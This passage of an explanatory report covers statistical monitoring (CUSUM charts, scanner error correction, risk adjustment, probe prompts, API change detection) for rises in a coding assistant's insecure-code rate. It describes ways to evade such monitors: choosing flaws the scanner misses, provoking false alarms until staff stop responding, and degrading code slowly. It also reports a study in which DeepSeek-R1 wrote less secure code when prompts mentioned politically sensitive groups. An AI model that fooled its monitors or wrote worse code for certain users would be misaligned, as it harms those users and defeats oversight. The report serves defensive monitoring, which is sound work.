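| CodeQL | 11.2% and 11.7% | 3% and 9% | 132,000 |
| CodeQL and Semgrep agree | 6.2% and 6.7% | 5% and 13% | 72,000 |

False positives do much more damage than missed flaws, because secure outputs far outnumber insecure ones. For small changes in the flagged rate, the information per output is approximately

[(sensitivity − false-positive rate) × (p1 − p0)]² / [2q(1 − q)]

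where q is the normal flagged rate. If the difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate halves while q stays the same, the delay becomes four times as long.

This formula squares the rise p1 − p0, while false positives keep q almost constant, so flaws that are ten times rarer take about a hundred times as many outputs to detect. With a scanner that has 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, and a threshold of 13.8, detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% takes about 600,000 outputs, or two months for the large service. Detecting a rise from 0.01% to 0.03% takes about 58 million outputs, or 16 years. Lowering the threshold barely helps with the rarer flaw. If the threshold gives an average run length of one million outputs between false alarms, an alarm still takes about 660,000 outputs when the rate has tripled, so the monitor hardly distinguishes a threefold rise from no change.

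The last two rows of the table are probably too pessimistic for everyday code. Firouzi and Ghafari's samples came from security-relevant tasks, whereas everyday changes such as renaming a variable give a scanner little to flag. Semgrep flagged only 1.7% of the commits in Liu and colleagues' study, so its false-positive rate there was at most about 1.7%. If 1% of outputs were insecure, and Semgrep flagged 54% of those and 1.7% of all outputs, the delay would be about 4,900. This estimate is rough because the 54% and 1.7% figures come from different kinds of code, but it shows that operators need to measure the false-positive rate on their own traffic.

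### Correcting for inspection errors

Factory inspectors also misjudge items, and statisticians have developed corrections for this. Chen and Yang (2022), in *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction*, start from the formula for the flagged rate and turn it around:

insecure-code rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, (7.25% − 5%) / 75% gives back the true 3%. Chen and Yang applied the correction to inspections of cardboard juice cans, 11.1% of which had been recorded as defective. Nobody had measured the inspectors' errors, so Chen and Yang tried two possibilities. The true rate was 6.8% if the inspectors classified 95% of both good and bad cans correctly, and 10.3% if they classified 99% correctly. To choose between such answers, operators need a separate sample with both the true status of each item and the inspector's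 verdict.

In Chen and Yang's simulations, the corrected chart detected a rise about as quickly as a chart based on the true status of each item. This result cannot hold for a real scanner. The correction subtracts one constant from every mark and divides by another, so the corrected and uncorrected charts raise alarms at exactly the same moments if their limits are set for the same average run length. The correction gives operators a readable estimate of the insecure-code rate, but it cannot recover information the scanner has lost.

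Operators still need the formula to choose the raised rate for the CUSUM. If they measure a normal flagged rate of 5.75% and want to detect a tripling of insecure code, the correct raised flagged rate is 7.25%. Operators who instead triple the flagged rate itself, to 17.25%, would usually miss the change, because the CUSUM's sum would fall by an average of about 0.04 per output even after the insecure-code rate had tripled.

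### When the scanner changes

If a scanner update increases the false-positive rate from 5% to 6.5%, the flagged rate rises to about 7.25%, just as it does when the insecure-code rate triples. If the update instead lowers the false-positive rate to about 3.5% on the day the insecure-code rate triples, the flagged rate stays close to 5.75% and hides the rise. After an alarm, operators can check whether a scanner change contributed by running the current scanner on stored outputs from before the suspected change. If it flags more of them than were flagged originally, the scanner is at least part of the cause.

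A scanner's error rates can also change without an update. *signal detection for human error correction in quality control*, a paper on human inspection, models inspectors whose error rates vary with the share of defective items. A static analyser's rules don't change with the number of flaws it has seen, but its sensitivity depends on which kinds of flaw the assistant writes. Suppose the additional 2% of insecure outputs have a new kind of flaw that the scanner finds only 10% of the time. The flagged rate then rises from 5.75% to 5.85%, and the delay grows to about 1.5 million outputs. An intruder who can test code against the same scanner could choose such a flaw.

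### Why most alarms can be false

An individual flag is weak evidence, but the CUSUM combines many flags before it raises an alarm, so its alarms are much more reliable. They can still be mostly false. The large service scans 3.65 million outputs a year, so an average run length of one million gives 3.65 false alarms a year. If the assistant really deteriorates once a year and the monitor detects it, the share of alarms that are real is

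1 / (1 + 3.65) = 21.5%

or about one in five. If real changes come only once in ten years, fewer than 3% of alarms are real. The small team has a false alarm only about every 14 years, so with one real change a year, 93% of its alarms are real.

Intrusion detection systems, which search computer activity for signs of an attack, have the same problem, as Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result by the accuracy of the test alone. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives greatly outnumber real cases.

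Axelsson then imagines a small office network that records a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten entries each, so one entry in 50,000 belongs to an attack. Even a detector that recognises every attack entry needs a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. If it recognises only 70% of attack entries at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still real, so better detection makes little difference. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with full detection.

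Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring a detector like this. Studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its signals are false, though Axelsson knew of no experiments on intrusion detection itself. An attacker can exploit this by first setting off false alarms until the staff stop responding. Someone who planned to tamper with a coding assistant could do so by submitting requests that reliably produce flagged code.

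The comparison is only partly apt because Axelsson's detector judges each event separately, while a CUSUM can reduce false alarms by collecting a little more evidence. If there is one real change a year, the large service needs an average run length of about 33 million outputs for nine in ten alarms to be real. This requires raising the threshold by 3.5, which lengthens the delay by about 270 outputs, or less than 40 minutes. With the 80% and 5% scanner, the delay grows by about 1,800 outputs, or a little over four hours. A service this large should therefore use an average run length longer than one million outputs.

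*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies in which operators wait before responding to signals that are often false, because acting on every signal takes a lot of resources and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. After a CUSUM alarm, the operators of the large service could check 500 fresh outputs and act only if at least ten are insecure. With a perfect scanner, this would confirm about 93% of real rises to a 3% rate and only about 3% of false alarms. This check takes longer than raising the threshold and misses some real rises, so it is mainly useful for letting a slower, more accurate judge examine the fresh outputs.

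A higher threshold or a second check with the same scanner reduces only the false alarms caused by chance. If an update permanently increases the scanner's false-positive rate, the flagged rate rises too, and the CUSUM will eventually reach any threshold. The calculated 3.65 false alarms a year do not include such cases, so the share of alarms caused by worse code can be considerably lower than the formula gives.

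### Confirming flags with a second scanner

Operators can reduce false positives by sending every flagged output to a second scanner and counting only the flags it confirms. Suppose the second scanner has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and its errors are independent of the first one's. The combined sensitivity is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and the combined false-positive rate is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%. The detection delay falls from 7,200 outputs to about 2,170. At the normal rate, 59% of the confirmed flags are real instead of 14%, and the second scanner checks fewer than 6% of outputs.

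The benefit of adding a second scanner depends heavily on the two making independent errors. They often don't, because code that misleads one scanner tends to mislead others. Firouzi and Ghafari's two analysers both flagged 30% of the insecure samples and 6% of the secure ones, whereas independent errors would have given about 18% and 3.5%. If the second scanner in the example confirms 60% of the first one's false flags instead of 10%, the delay is about 5,700 outputs and most of the benefit disappears. A static analyser is therefore probably better paired with a language model that reads the code, or a test that runs it, than with another static analyser.

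### Scanning risky tasks more often

If the best judge is too expensive to run on every output, operators can use it mainly where flaws are likely. Suppose again that 5% of requests are risky and 20% of those result in insecure code, and that the large service can check 500 of its 10,000 daily outputs. In a random sample, 1% of outputs are insecure, and detecting a threefold rise takes about 1,050 checks, or just over two days. If the judge checks only risky tasks, the same rise takes the rate from 20% to 60%, and detecting it takes about 36 checks, or less than two hours.

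Scanner errors also matter much less where flaws are common. On the risky tasks, the scanner with 80% sensitivity and 5% false positives would need about 62 checks instead of 36. But its false-positive rate may be higher on these tasks because they contain more code that looks dangerous.

A monitor that checks only risky tasks misses any rise elsewhere. Operators could instead run 450 checks on risky tasks and 50 on the other 9,500 outputs. To estimate the overall rate of insecure code, they must weight each finding by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a flaw in a risky task counts as 1.1 flaws and one in an ordinary task as 190. A single finding among the ordinary tasks would therefore raise the estimate sharply. The CUSUM can avoid these weights by scoring each output using the normal and raised rates for its own group.

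All this assumes that the operators can recognise risky tasks before they scan the code, that they sample at random within each group, and that the groups stay comparable over time. If an automatic classifier sorts the requests, an update to it could change the measured rates, just as a scanner update does.

Operators can also run fewer checks while the CUSUM is at zero, when there is no evidence of a rise. In the running example, the CUSUM is at zero about 45% of the time at the normal rate. Checking every second output during those periods would reduce the number of checks by about 30% and delay detection of a jump to 3% by only about 50 outputs.

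### Counting milder flaws as a proxy

For very rare flaws, operators can monitor a more common, less serious problem that they expect to increase at the same time. Suppose that serious flaws occur in 0.1% of outputs and mild ones in 5%. If a change triples the serious flaws and increases the mild ones by half, to 7.5%, detecting it takes about 2,400 outputs when monitoring the mild flaws and 10,650 when monitoring the serious ones. If the mild flaws increase by only a tenth, to 5.5%, monitoring them takes about 54,000 outputs. In this example, monitoring the mild flaws is faster only if they increase by more than about 23%.

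Existing measurements give little reason to expect serious and mild flaws to rise together. In Mao and colleagues' comparison of AI-written and human code, the number of high-risk alerts did not rise and fall with the total, and in the Bochum study some newer models did worse on particular weaknesses while improving overall. An intruder who adds one kind of serious flaw also has no reason to add mild flaws such as unused variables.

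A closer proxy is the same dangerous construction in places where nobody can exploit it yet, such as a shell command made entirely of fixed text. An assistant that starts building commands carelessly will probably do so in both harmless and dangerous places, so the harmless cases give an earlier warning. Operators would still need to check in past outputs that the rates of harmless and exploitable cases rose and fell together, and should keep a separate monitor for the serious flaws.

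Each kind of serious flaw also needs its own monitor, because a rise in only one kind may barely change the total. If ten kinds each occur in 0.1% of outputs and one of them triples, the total rises only from 1% to 1.2%, and a CUSUM of the total takes about 73,000 outputs to detect the change. Ten separate CUSUMs, with their thresholds raised from 13.8 to 16.1 to keep the overall false-alarm guarantee, detect it after about 12,400. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) similarly uses a separate test for each account to look for fraud in rating networks. If all ten kinds triple at once, a single CUSUM of the total is much faster, so operators should run both.

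## Telling a change in the model from a change in the requests

If the users of a coding assistant switch from Python scripts to C programs, its insecure-code rate rises even though the assistant is no worse. A monitor that tracks only the overall rate of live output raises the same alarm as it would if the assistant had become worse. Operators can adjust each output's score to account for the user's request, or they can send the assistant a fixed set of their own requests.

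### How the case mix moves the rate

The *case mix* is the blend of tasks, programming languages and users from which the outputs come. Suppose that 90% of requests in the running example are for Python, where 0.5% of outputs are insecure, and 10% are for C, where 5.5% are. The overall rate is then

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%

If the share of C grows to half, the overall rate rises to 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 5.5% = 3%. The CUSUM raises an alarm after about 1,050 outputs, as it would if the assistant had started writing insecure code three times as often on the same mix of requests. A higher threshold would only postpone this alarm, because the rate stays at 3% as long as half the requests are for C.

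Gaps of this size between languages are realistic, since the Bochum study found larger ones for some kinds of flaw. One new customer who writes firmware, or the start of a university term, could change the mix of requests within days.

A change in the mix of requests can also hide a deterioration in the model. Suppose the odds of a flaw triple in both languages just as users stop asking for C. The overall rate rises only to about 1.5%. A CUSUM designed to detect a jump to 3% tends to rise only when the rate is above 1.82%, so it would take more than 100,000 outputs on average to raise an alarm.

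### Words that have nothing to do with the task

Programming language is an obvious feature of a request to record, but other features can matter too. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes an experiment in which irrelevant words in the request appeared to change how often a model wrote vulnerable code. CrowdStrike tested the original open version of DeepSeek-R1, without the filters of DeepSeek's own app.

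The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories. They combined each task with 121 versions of a system prompt, which began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and could continue with a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent each of the 6,050 combinations to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

CrowdStrike found vulnerabilities in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

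The evidence for any single phrase is weaker than the total of 30,250 requests suggests, because each version of the system prompt produced only 250 programs. The 27.2% therefore has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, or more if the five programs for one task tend to share a flaw. With 121 versions, a few would stand out by chance, and CrowdStrike publishes no statistical tests that correct for this. A language model judged the programs, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 randomly chosen responses that a person had also scored. That check doesn't show whether the model was more likely to wrongly flag code that mentioned Tibet.

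In a follow-up test, the model repeatedly built a website for a Uyghur community group. Every version had severe flaws, and 35% hashed passwords insecurely or not at all. The flaws in a football fan club's website were much less severe. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training for political conformity may have taught the model negative associations with these words, but has no direct evidence of the cause.

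If the effect is real, the measured rate of insecure code could rise because more customers had put such words in their system prompts, and adjusting for language and type of task would not remove that rise. Refusals can also distort the rate. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, so operators who count refusals as secure outputs would record an improvement. They should leave refusals out of the insecure-code rate and count them separately.

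### Scoring each output against its own prediction

Surgeons face the same problem, because a hospital that accepts sicker patients will have more deaths. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapts the CUSUM to this problem by predicting each patient's risk before the operation and scoring the outcome against that prediction.

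For code, operators would first predict p, the chance that the unchanged assistant writes a flaw in response to each request. They can estimate p with a logistic regression, which gives each feature of a request a weight and converts the total into a probability. They then choose an odds ratio R, the factor by which the deterioration they want to detect would multiply the odds of a flaw. The odds are the chance of a flaw divided by the chance of none. Steiner and colleagues use an odds ratio because each patient has a different baseline risk. Multiplying the odds also keeps the resulting probability from exceeding 100%, whereas tripling a 50% chance directly would give 150%.

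If the odds rise by the factor R, the chance of a flaw becomes Rp / (1 − p + Rp). The log-likelihood ratio for one output is therefore

W = ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp) if the output is insecure

W = −ln(1 − p + Rp) if the output is secure

The rest of the CUSUM stays the same. The table applies the formula to the Python and C example with R = 3.

| Request | Predicted chance of a flaw | Chance if the odds triple | Score if insecure | Score if secure | Average score before a change |
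|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.089 | −0.010 | −0.004 |
| C | 5.5% | 14.9% | 0.994 | −0.104 | −0.044 |

One flawed Python output raises the sum by about as much as 109 secure Python outputs lower it. For C, the figure is only about ten. As long as the assistant is unchanged, the average score is negative for both languages, so the sum tends to fall whatever the mix of Python and C. With the unadjusted scores, the average C output adds 0.041 to the sum, which is why a shift to C caused an alarm.

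The threshold h = 13.8 still guarantees an average run length of at least one million outputs for any mix of requests, because the gambler's bet is fair on every request when the chance of a flaw is as predicted. The adjustment also does not slow detection. When 10% of requests are for C, the adjusted CUSUM detects a tripling of the odds of a flaw after about 1,190 outputs, compared with 1,230 for an unadjusted CUSUM designed for the same rise in the overall rate.

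Steiner and colleagues tried the method on records of 6,994 heart operations, in which the predicted risk of death ranged from 2.5% to 86%. On the unadjusted chart, trainee surgeons appeared better than their colleagues and an experienced surgeon appeared worse. Both signals disappeared after the adjustment, because the trainees had operated on lower-risk patients.

A simpler chart keeps a running total of observed deaths minus predicted deaths. For coding assistants, each insecure output would add 1 − p and each secure one would subtract p. Steiner and colleagues set both charts to average about 9,600 patients between false alarms and found that the simpler one needed 485 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, while the log-likelihood chart needed 215.

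The prediction should use only what is known before the assistant answers. Steiner and colleagues note that the surgical risk score leaves out some real risk factors because surgeons judge them subjectively, and a surgeon who rated every patient as difficult would always seem to do better than predicted. Operators could create a similar problem by predicting flaws from the code itself. If they treat every program that runs a shell command as high-risk, an assistant that starts using shell commands needlessly will raise its own predicted flaw rate and partly hide the deterioration.

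### When the prediction is wrong

The adjustment corrects only for differences that the prediction includes. Suppose the operators measured the 5.5% rate for C when most C requests were for small utilities, and users then start asking for network servers, for which the unchanged assistant writes a flaw 12% of the time. The sum of the scores for C rises once the true rate passes about 9.5%, so the monitor will raise a false alarm. After an alarm, operators therefore need to look for a feature that the insecure outputs share and the prediction leaves out.

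The formula can fit badly even with the right features. *Risk-adjusted CUSUM charts under model error* (Knoth, Wittenberg and Gan, 2019) examines charts for monitoring surgical outcomes whose logistic regression had the wrong shape. The effect ranged from almost none to a doubling of the false-alarm rate, depending on the mix of patients.

A small calibration sample adds random error. Jones and Steiner (2012), in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, repeatedly drew samples of 760 patients, with about 50 deaths each, from the same surgical records. They used each sample to set up a chart with an intended average run length of 1,000 patients. The true average run length ranged from 564 to 1,420 patients across the charts. Samples five times as large reduced the standard deviation of the true average run length from 132 to 57.

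Most of this error came from uncertainty about the overall death rate, not from the adjustment. Operators who already have enough data to estimate p0 well can therefore add a simple adjustment without adding much error. At a flaw rate of 1%, collecting fifty flaws takes about 5,000 calibration outputs. Errors will probably be larger than in surgery, though, because an average run length of one million requires a much higher threshold than one of 1,000, and a given error in the normal rate changes the run length by a larger factor when the threshold is higher.

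A change in the mix can also affect the false-alarm rate of a chart whose predictions are right, if its operators have tuned the threshold to a particular mix. In *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, Wittenberg (2022) calculated false-alarm rates for more than 100,000 mixes of patients. In some cases a change in the mix almost doubled the expected number of false alarms. For code, a threshold of 13.8 guarantees an average run length of at least one million for every mix, but operators may lower it to the value that gives exactly one million for today's mix. If users then move to riskier tasks, flaws become more frequent and the average run length can fall below one million, even though the assistant is unchanged.

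Steiner and colleagues also recommend a second CUSUM to detect improvement. If the assistant has become safer, or the predictions were too high from the start, the chart for deterioration becomes less sensitive without any visible sign. When the improvement chart raises an alarm, the operators should estimate the rates again.

### Repeated flaws from one session

Risk adjustment doesn't correct for a flaw that the assistant repeats within a session, because the request alone doesn't predict which sessions will have such repetition.

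Repeated flaws make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose every flaw appears five times in quick succession, and these bursts are rare enough to keep the overall rate at 1%. Each burst adds about 5.5 to the sum, so three bursts close together trigger an alarm that would otherwise take thirteen separate flaws. With h = 13.8, the average run length falls from about 160 million outputs to about 12,000, or one false alarm every 29 hours on the large service. Even if every flaw appears only twice, the average run length is about 320,000, which is too short to meet the requirement.

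Counting each session once solves most of this problem and delays detection only a little. Suppose each session has ten outputs and the outputs are independent, so the precaution is unnecessary. At the normal rate, 9.6% of sessions contain at least one flaw, and after the jump 26.3% do. A CUSUM of sessions detects the change after about 120 sessions, or 1,200 outputs, compared with 1,050 for a CUSUM of single outputs. Longer sessions are more likely to contain a flaw, so the operators have to include session length in the prediction.

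Flawed outputs can also be correlated across sessions. Hundreds of students may paste in the same exercise on the same evening and all get the same flawed answer. Operators can group nearly identical requests and count each group once a day, but this gives little weight to a flaw that reaches many people.

### Watching parts of the traffic separately

A pooled monitor is also slow when only some users receive worse code. Suppose that the assistant deteriorates only for requests in Go, which make up a tenth of the traffic, and that the rate there jumps from 1% to 3%. The pooled rate moves to

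0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3% = 1.2%

Even a CUSUM designed for this rise needs about 72,800 outputs to detect it, as it does when one of ten kinds of flaw triples. That takes more than a week on the large service, during which the assistant produces about 146 more insecure outputs than normal. A CUSUM that receives only the Go outputs needs 1,050 of them. The service produces that many in about 10,500 total outputs, or roughly a day, and only about 21 of them are extra insecure outputs.

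This speed doesn't require more false alarms. If the operators divide all traffic into ten equal slices and give each slice its own CUSUM with h = 13.8, each chart averages at least one million outputs from its slice between false alarms. Each slice receives a tenth of the traffic, so each chart averages at most one false alarm per ten million total outputs, and the ten charts together average at most one per million. The same holds for slices of unequal size, as long as every output belongs to exactly one slice. Separate charts for ten kinds of flaw needed a higher threshold because every output entered all ten charts.

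When the whole assistant deteriorates, the slice charts raise an alarm more slowly than the pooled chart because each receives only a tenth of the evidence. Operators should therefore also keep the pooled chart. Giving half the false-alarm allowance to the pooled chart and half to the slice charts raises every threshold by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which delays the pooled alarm by only about 50 outputs.

They can also slice the same traffic in several ways, such as by language, by customer and by type of task. Every output then enters three charts, so the thresholds have to rise by ln 3 = 1.1, and detection within a slice takes about 8% longer. Low traffic slows detection more. Detecting a tripling in a slice with 1% of the traffic takes about 105,000 outputs across all slices, or ten days on the large service. The small team scans only 200 outputs a day, so even a slice with a tenth of its traffic would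 take over seven weeks.

### Slices that nobody thought to define

Operators can automatically look for groups of requests that they would not have thought to monitor, such as those with system prompts that mention Tibet. They can sort requests by wording, customer, files involved or libraries used in the code, and compare the insecure-code rate in each group with the rate predicted for that group.

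On the large service, a group with 1% of the traffic has 700 outputs a week, of which seven are normally insecure. If its rate triples, the average count rises to 21. A normal group would reach 21 by chance only about once in 70,000 weeks. With 21 as the alarm threshold, the operators could search 1,000 such groups every week with about a 1.4% chance of any false alarm in each search. They would detect a tripled rate in about half of the weeks in which it lasted all week. A running CUSUM for each group would also use evidence from earlier weeks.

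For groups with a thousandth of the traffic, the search mostly fails. The weekly count would rise from an average of 0.7 to 2.1, but among 1,000 groups, many would reach two or three by chance. A deterioration this narrow can go unnoticed for months unless it makes most of the group's outputs insecure. The search also depends on what the operators have stored. If they discard the system prompts, they cannot group outputs by what those prompts contained.

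### Sending the same requests again and again

Probe prompts are requests that never change, so a change in the case mix cannot affect their results. A lasting shift in those results must come from the assistant, the settings or the scanner. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, argues that such tests should run continuously, not only at release, since tools that record errors and response times cannot detect answers that are slightly wrong.

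The most direct probes for insecure code are benchmark tasks with attack tests, such as the 119 in CWEval. If the assistant normally fails 20% of them and the rate rises to 25%, a CUSUM with h = 13.8 takes about 1,870 answers to detect the change, or 16 passes through the tasks. At one pass an hour and 75 cents a pass, that would take 16 hours and cost about $12. Hourly passes produce about a million answers a year, so this threshold allows at most roughly one false alarm a year.

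Steiner and colleagues' formula makes the probes more efficient when p is set to each task's past failure rate. Tasks that the assistant nearly always fails then contribute almost nothing. Operators also need some private tasks, because a developer may train a later model on public ones, which would improve the results without improving ordinary code.

Cost has stopped outsiders from doing this on a large scale. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes repeated tests of specific abilities as informative but usually too expensive to run across many models and providers. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day on general tasks and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Hourly CWEval passes cost more, at $18 a day, but that is a small expense for a company monitoring its own assistant.

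Probes are particularly useful after an alarm on live traffic. If the assistant's answers to the probes have also become less secure, the assistant has probably changed. If they haven't, either users are asking for different things or the assistant has become worse only on requests unlike the probes.

Operators who have kept the earlier configuration can separate these two cases by replaying, for example, 1,000 recent live requests through both the old and the new configuration. If the assistant's rate of insecure output has risen from 1% to 3%, the old configuration will produce about ten insecure outputs and the new one about 30. If only the requests have become riskier, both will produce about 30. This comparison needs no risk model, but a team that rents its model from another company can run it only if the provider still offers the old version.

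### Detecting any change behind an interface

Outsiders can use three methods to check whether a provider has changed the model it serves. These methods compare the model's answers with its earlier answers or with those of a reference copy. They do not test whether code is secure.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from a reference model and from the interface. Their preferred measure of similarity between two answers counts the positions at which both have the same character or token. The distance between the two models is then

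average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the interface − 2 × average similarity between them

If both samples come from the same model, the distance between them is close to zero. The test flags a difference when the distance is larger than chance would explain.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected modified models at a median rate of 77.4%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm per test. The modifications included storing the weights at lower precision and adding a statistical watermark to the text. The test also detected when a model had been trained further on code by examining how it continued Wikipedia articles, so a probe can sometimes reveal a change meant for a different kind of task. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the method to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per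 audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

An hourly test of this kind is still expensive. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability tracking sends only the letter "x" and costs about a thousandth as much. It averages the log-probability of each possible first token over a day's requests and measures how far these averages move from one day to the next. In the survey of 189 endpoints, it raised an alarm only when the movement was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The researchers chose this strict rule because they had no confirmed changes to calibrate it on. They suggest that a CUSUM might do better, but did not try one.

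The method needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the model marketplace OpenRouter returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that doesn't need them. B3IT uses *border inputs*, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first token. At temperature zero, the model is supposed to choose the most probable token every time, but tiny numerical fluctuations decide between the tied tokens, so the answer varies from one request to the next. Even a very small change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two answers stops appearing.

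The researchers found border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that received more than one answer. They searched 131 endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers, and found at least one border input for 78% of the endpoints. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another, so the search has to start again after a model is replaced.

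The table compares the methods on small, deliberate modifications of open models. The detection score is the chance that a method gives a modified model a higher distance than an unmodified one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs assume hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The first two rows come from tests on five models and the last two from tests on nine.

| Method | Detection score | Cost per year |
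|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Model equality testing at temperature zero | 0.88 | $67 |
| B3IT | 0.90 | $2.20 |

B3IT therefore matched the best version of model equality testing at about a thirtieth of the cost. In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues ran it once a day for 23 days on 53 commercial endpoints and found eight lasting changes. Only one has direct confirmation, from the public change log of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, by which time the large service would have produced 40,000 outputs.

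None of these results is about security. One of the 37 changes that log-probability tracking found altered only how the interface displayed tokens, not their probabilities, so it probably had no effect on code. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in how often their code worked, and found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.39). Some distances were large because the two endpoints were wrong in different ways. A single new instruction, such as one to keep database code short, might barely change most answers but still triple the rate of SQL injection.

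These methods can be too sensitive. *KBF* (2026), a paper on identifying the model behind a reseller's interface, leaves B3IT and log-probability tracking out of its comparison because resellers often switch servers and settings. On such an interface, most alarms would come from changes that do not matter to users.

A cheap change detector is more useful as a trigger for the security probes. The 189 endpoints in the log-probability survey averaged 0.86 suspected changes a year each. Running 16 CWEval passes after each suspected change would cost about $10 a year per endpoint, compared with more than $6,500 for hourly passes. However, a change too small for the detector to pick up would never trigger the probes.

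### What probes miss

Every probe tests only the parts of the system it passes through. Requests sent straight to the model bypass the assistant's system prompt, file search and session handling. A one-question probe would have missed the Claude Code bug that appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

Faults that affect only some servers can be hard to detect. Chauvin and colleagues describe bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that went undetected for weeks in 2025, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If 16% of a probe's answers come from faulty servers, the distribution of its answers can shift by at most 16 percentage points, whereas the B3IT trial looked for shifts of more than 50. Log-probability tracking can also miss a change, because a provider that recognises the probe can keep answering it as it did before the change.

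CrowdStrike's experiment shows how much the context of a probe can matter. Fifty tasks with a neutral system prompt would have given the same 19% every week, however insecure the code became for users whose prompts mentioned Tibet. CrowdStrike advises companies to test an assistant in the environment where they will use it rather than rely on general benchmarks. For about $15, operators could run the 119 CWEval tasks through the complete product with 20 real customers' system prompts, and they could replace some of those prompts every week. Only live traffic can provide evidence about contexts they have not included, and it must be corrected for case mix.

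## Slow, deliberate degradation

The detection delays calculated so far assume that the insecure-code rate jumps once and stays at its new level. Someone with access to the system prompt or the training data could instead make the assistant's code gradually less secure, as could a long series of careless edits. The delay formulas would then no longer apply, because there is no single change point or raised rate, but the false-alarm guarantees would still hold, because they concern only periods when the rate is normal. Operators can still limit how many extra insecure outputs pass before an alarm, but only if they keep comparing the assistant's current rate with its original normal rate.

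### Rises too small for the chart

With the scores of a CUSUM designed for a jump from 1% to 3%, the sum changes at a true rate p by an average per output of

p × 1.099 − (1 − p) × 0.0204

which is zero when

p = 0.0204 / (1.099 + 0.0204) = 1.82%

The sum tends to rise only when the flaw rate is above this level. At lower rates it tends to fall, and it reaches the threshold only when many flaws happen to come close together. At a steady 1.8%, that still takes only about 10,000 outputs, but the wait grows very quickly as the rate falls.

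A mixture, which averages the evidence for several candidate raised rates, largely solves this problem if some of the candidates are low. The table compares the CUSUM for 3% with a mixture that gives equal weight to 1.2%, 1.5%, 2%, 3% and 10%. Both guarantee an average run length of one million.

| True rate | CUSUM for 3%: outputs until alarm | Extra insecure outputs | Mixture: outputs until alarm | Extra insecure outputs |
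|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 5,000,000 | 10,000 | 81,000 | 160 |
| 1.5% | 100,000 | 510 | 14,100 | 70 |
| 3% | 1,050 | 21 | 1,170 | 23 |

The mixture works because each candidate rate has its own break-even rate, roughly halfway between the normal rate and the candidate, which is 1.10% for the 1.2% candidate. Operators can add still lower candidates, but even then, detecting a rise to 1.1% takes about 320,000 outputs. The large service scans that many in 32 days, while the small team takes more than four years.

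### Fixed and rolling baselines

All these figures assume a *fixed baseline*, a normal rate that the operators set once and keep. Many monitoring systems instead use a *rolling baseline*, which they re-estimate from recent data because normal behaviour changes for legitimate reasons.

Fixed baselines can go badly out of date. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and re-estimated baselines on recordings from three industrial test beds that contain staged attacks. On a water-treatment recording, they set each detector's limit so that 1% of normal moments in the training data exceeded it. In the later test data, about 80% of normal moments exceeded the limit for four of the five detectors. Re-estimating the baseline every hour, except while alarms were unusually frequent, cut that share to 1.3% for one of those four.

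Without those pauses, the rolling baseline came to include part of a ten-hour attack. The chance that a moment under attack scored higher than a normal one was 81.4% with the fixed baseline, 77.1% with the rolling baseline, and 80.2% with the rolling baseline and pauses. Pausing would not help against a change so slow that it causes no extra alarms.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the same conflict in simulated groups of AI agents that asked each other questions and stored the replies. The correct answers to some questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. At each step, the researchers condensed the whole group's behaviour into one number and checked it with a Shewhart chart. The chart raised repeated alarms while the agents were only learning new facts if its limits came from an early calibration period, but few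 if they came from the latest 200 steps.

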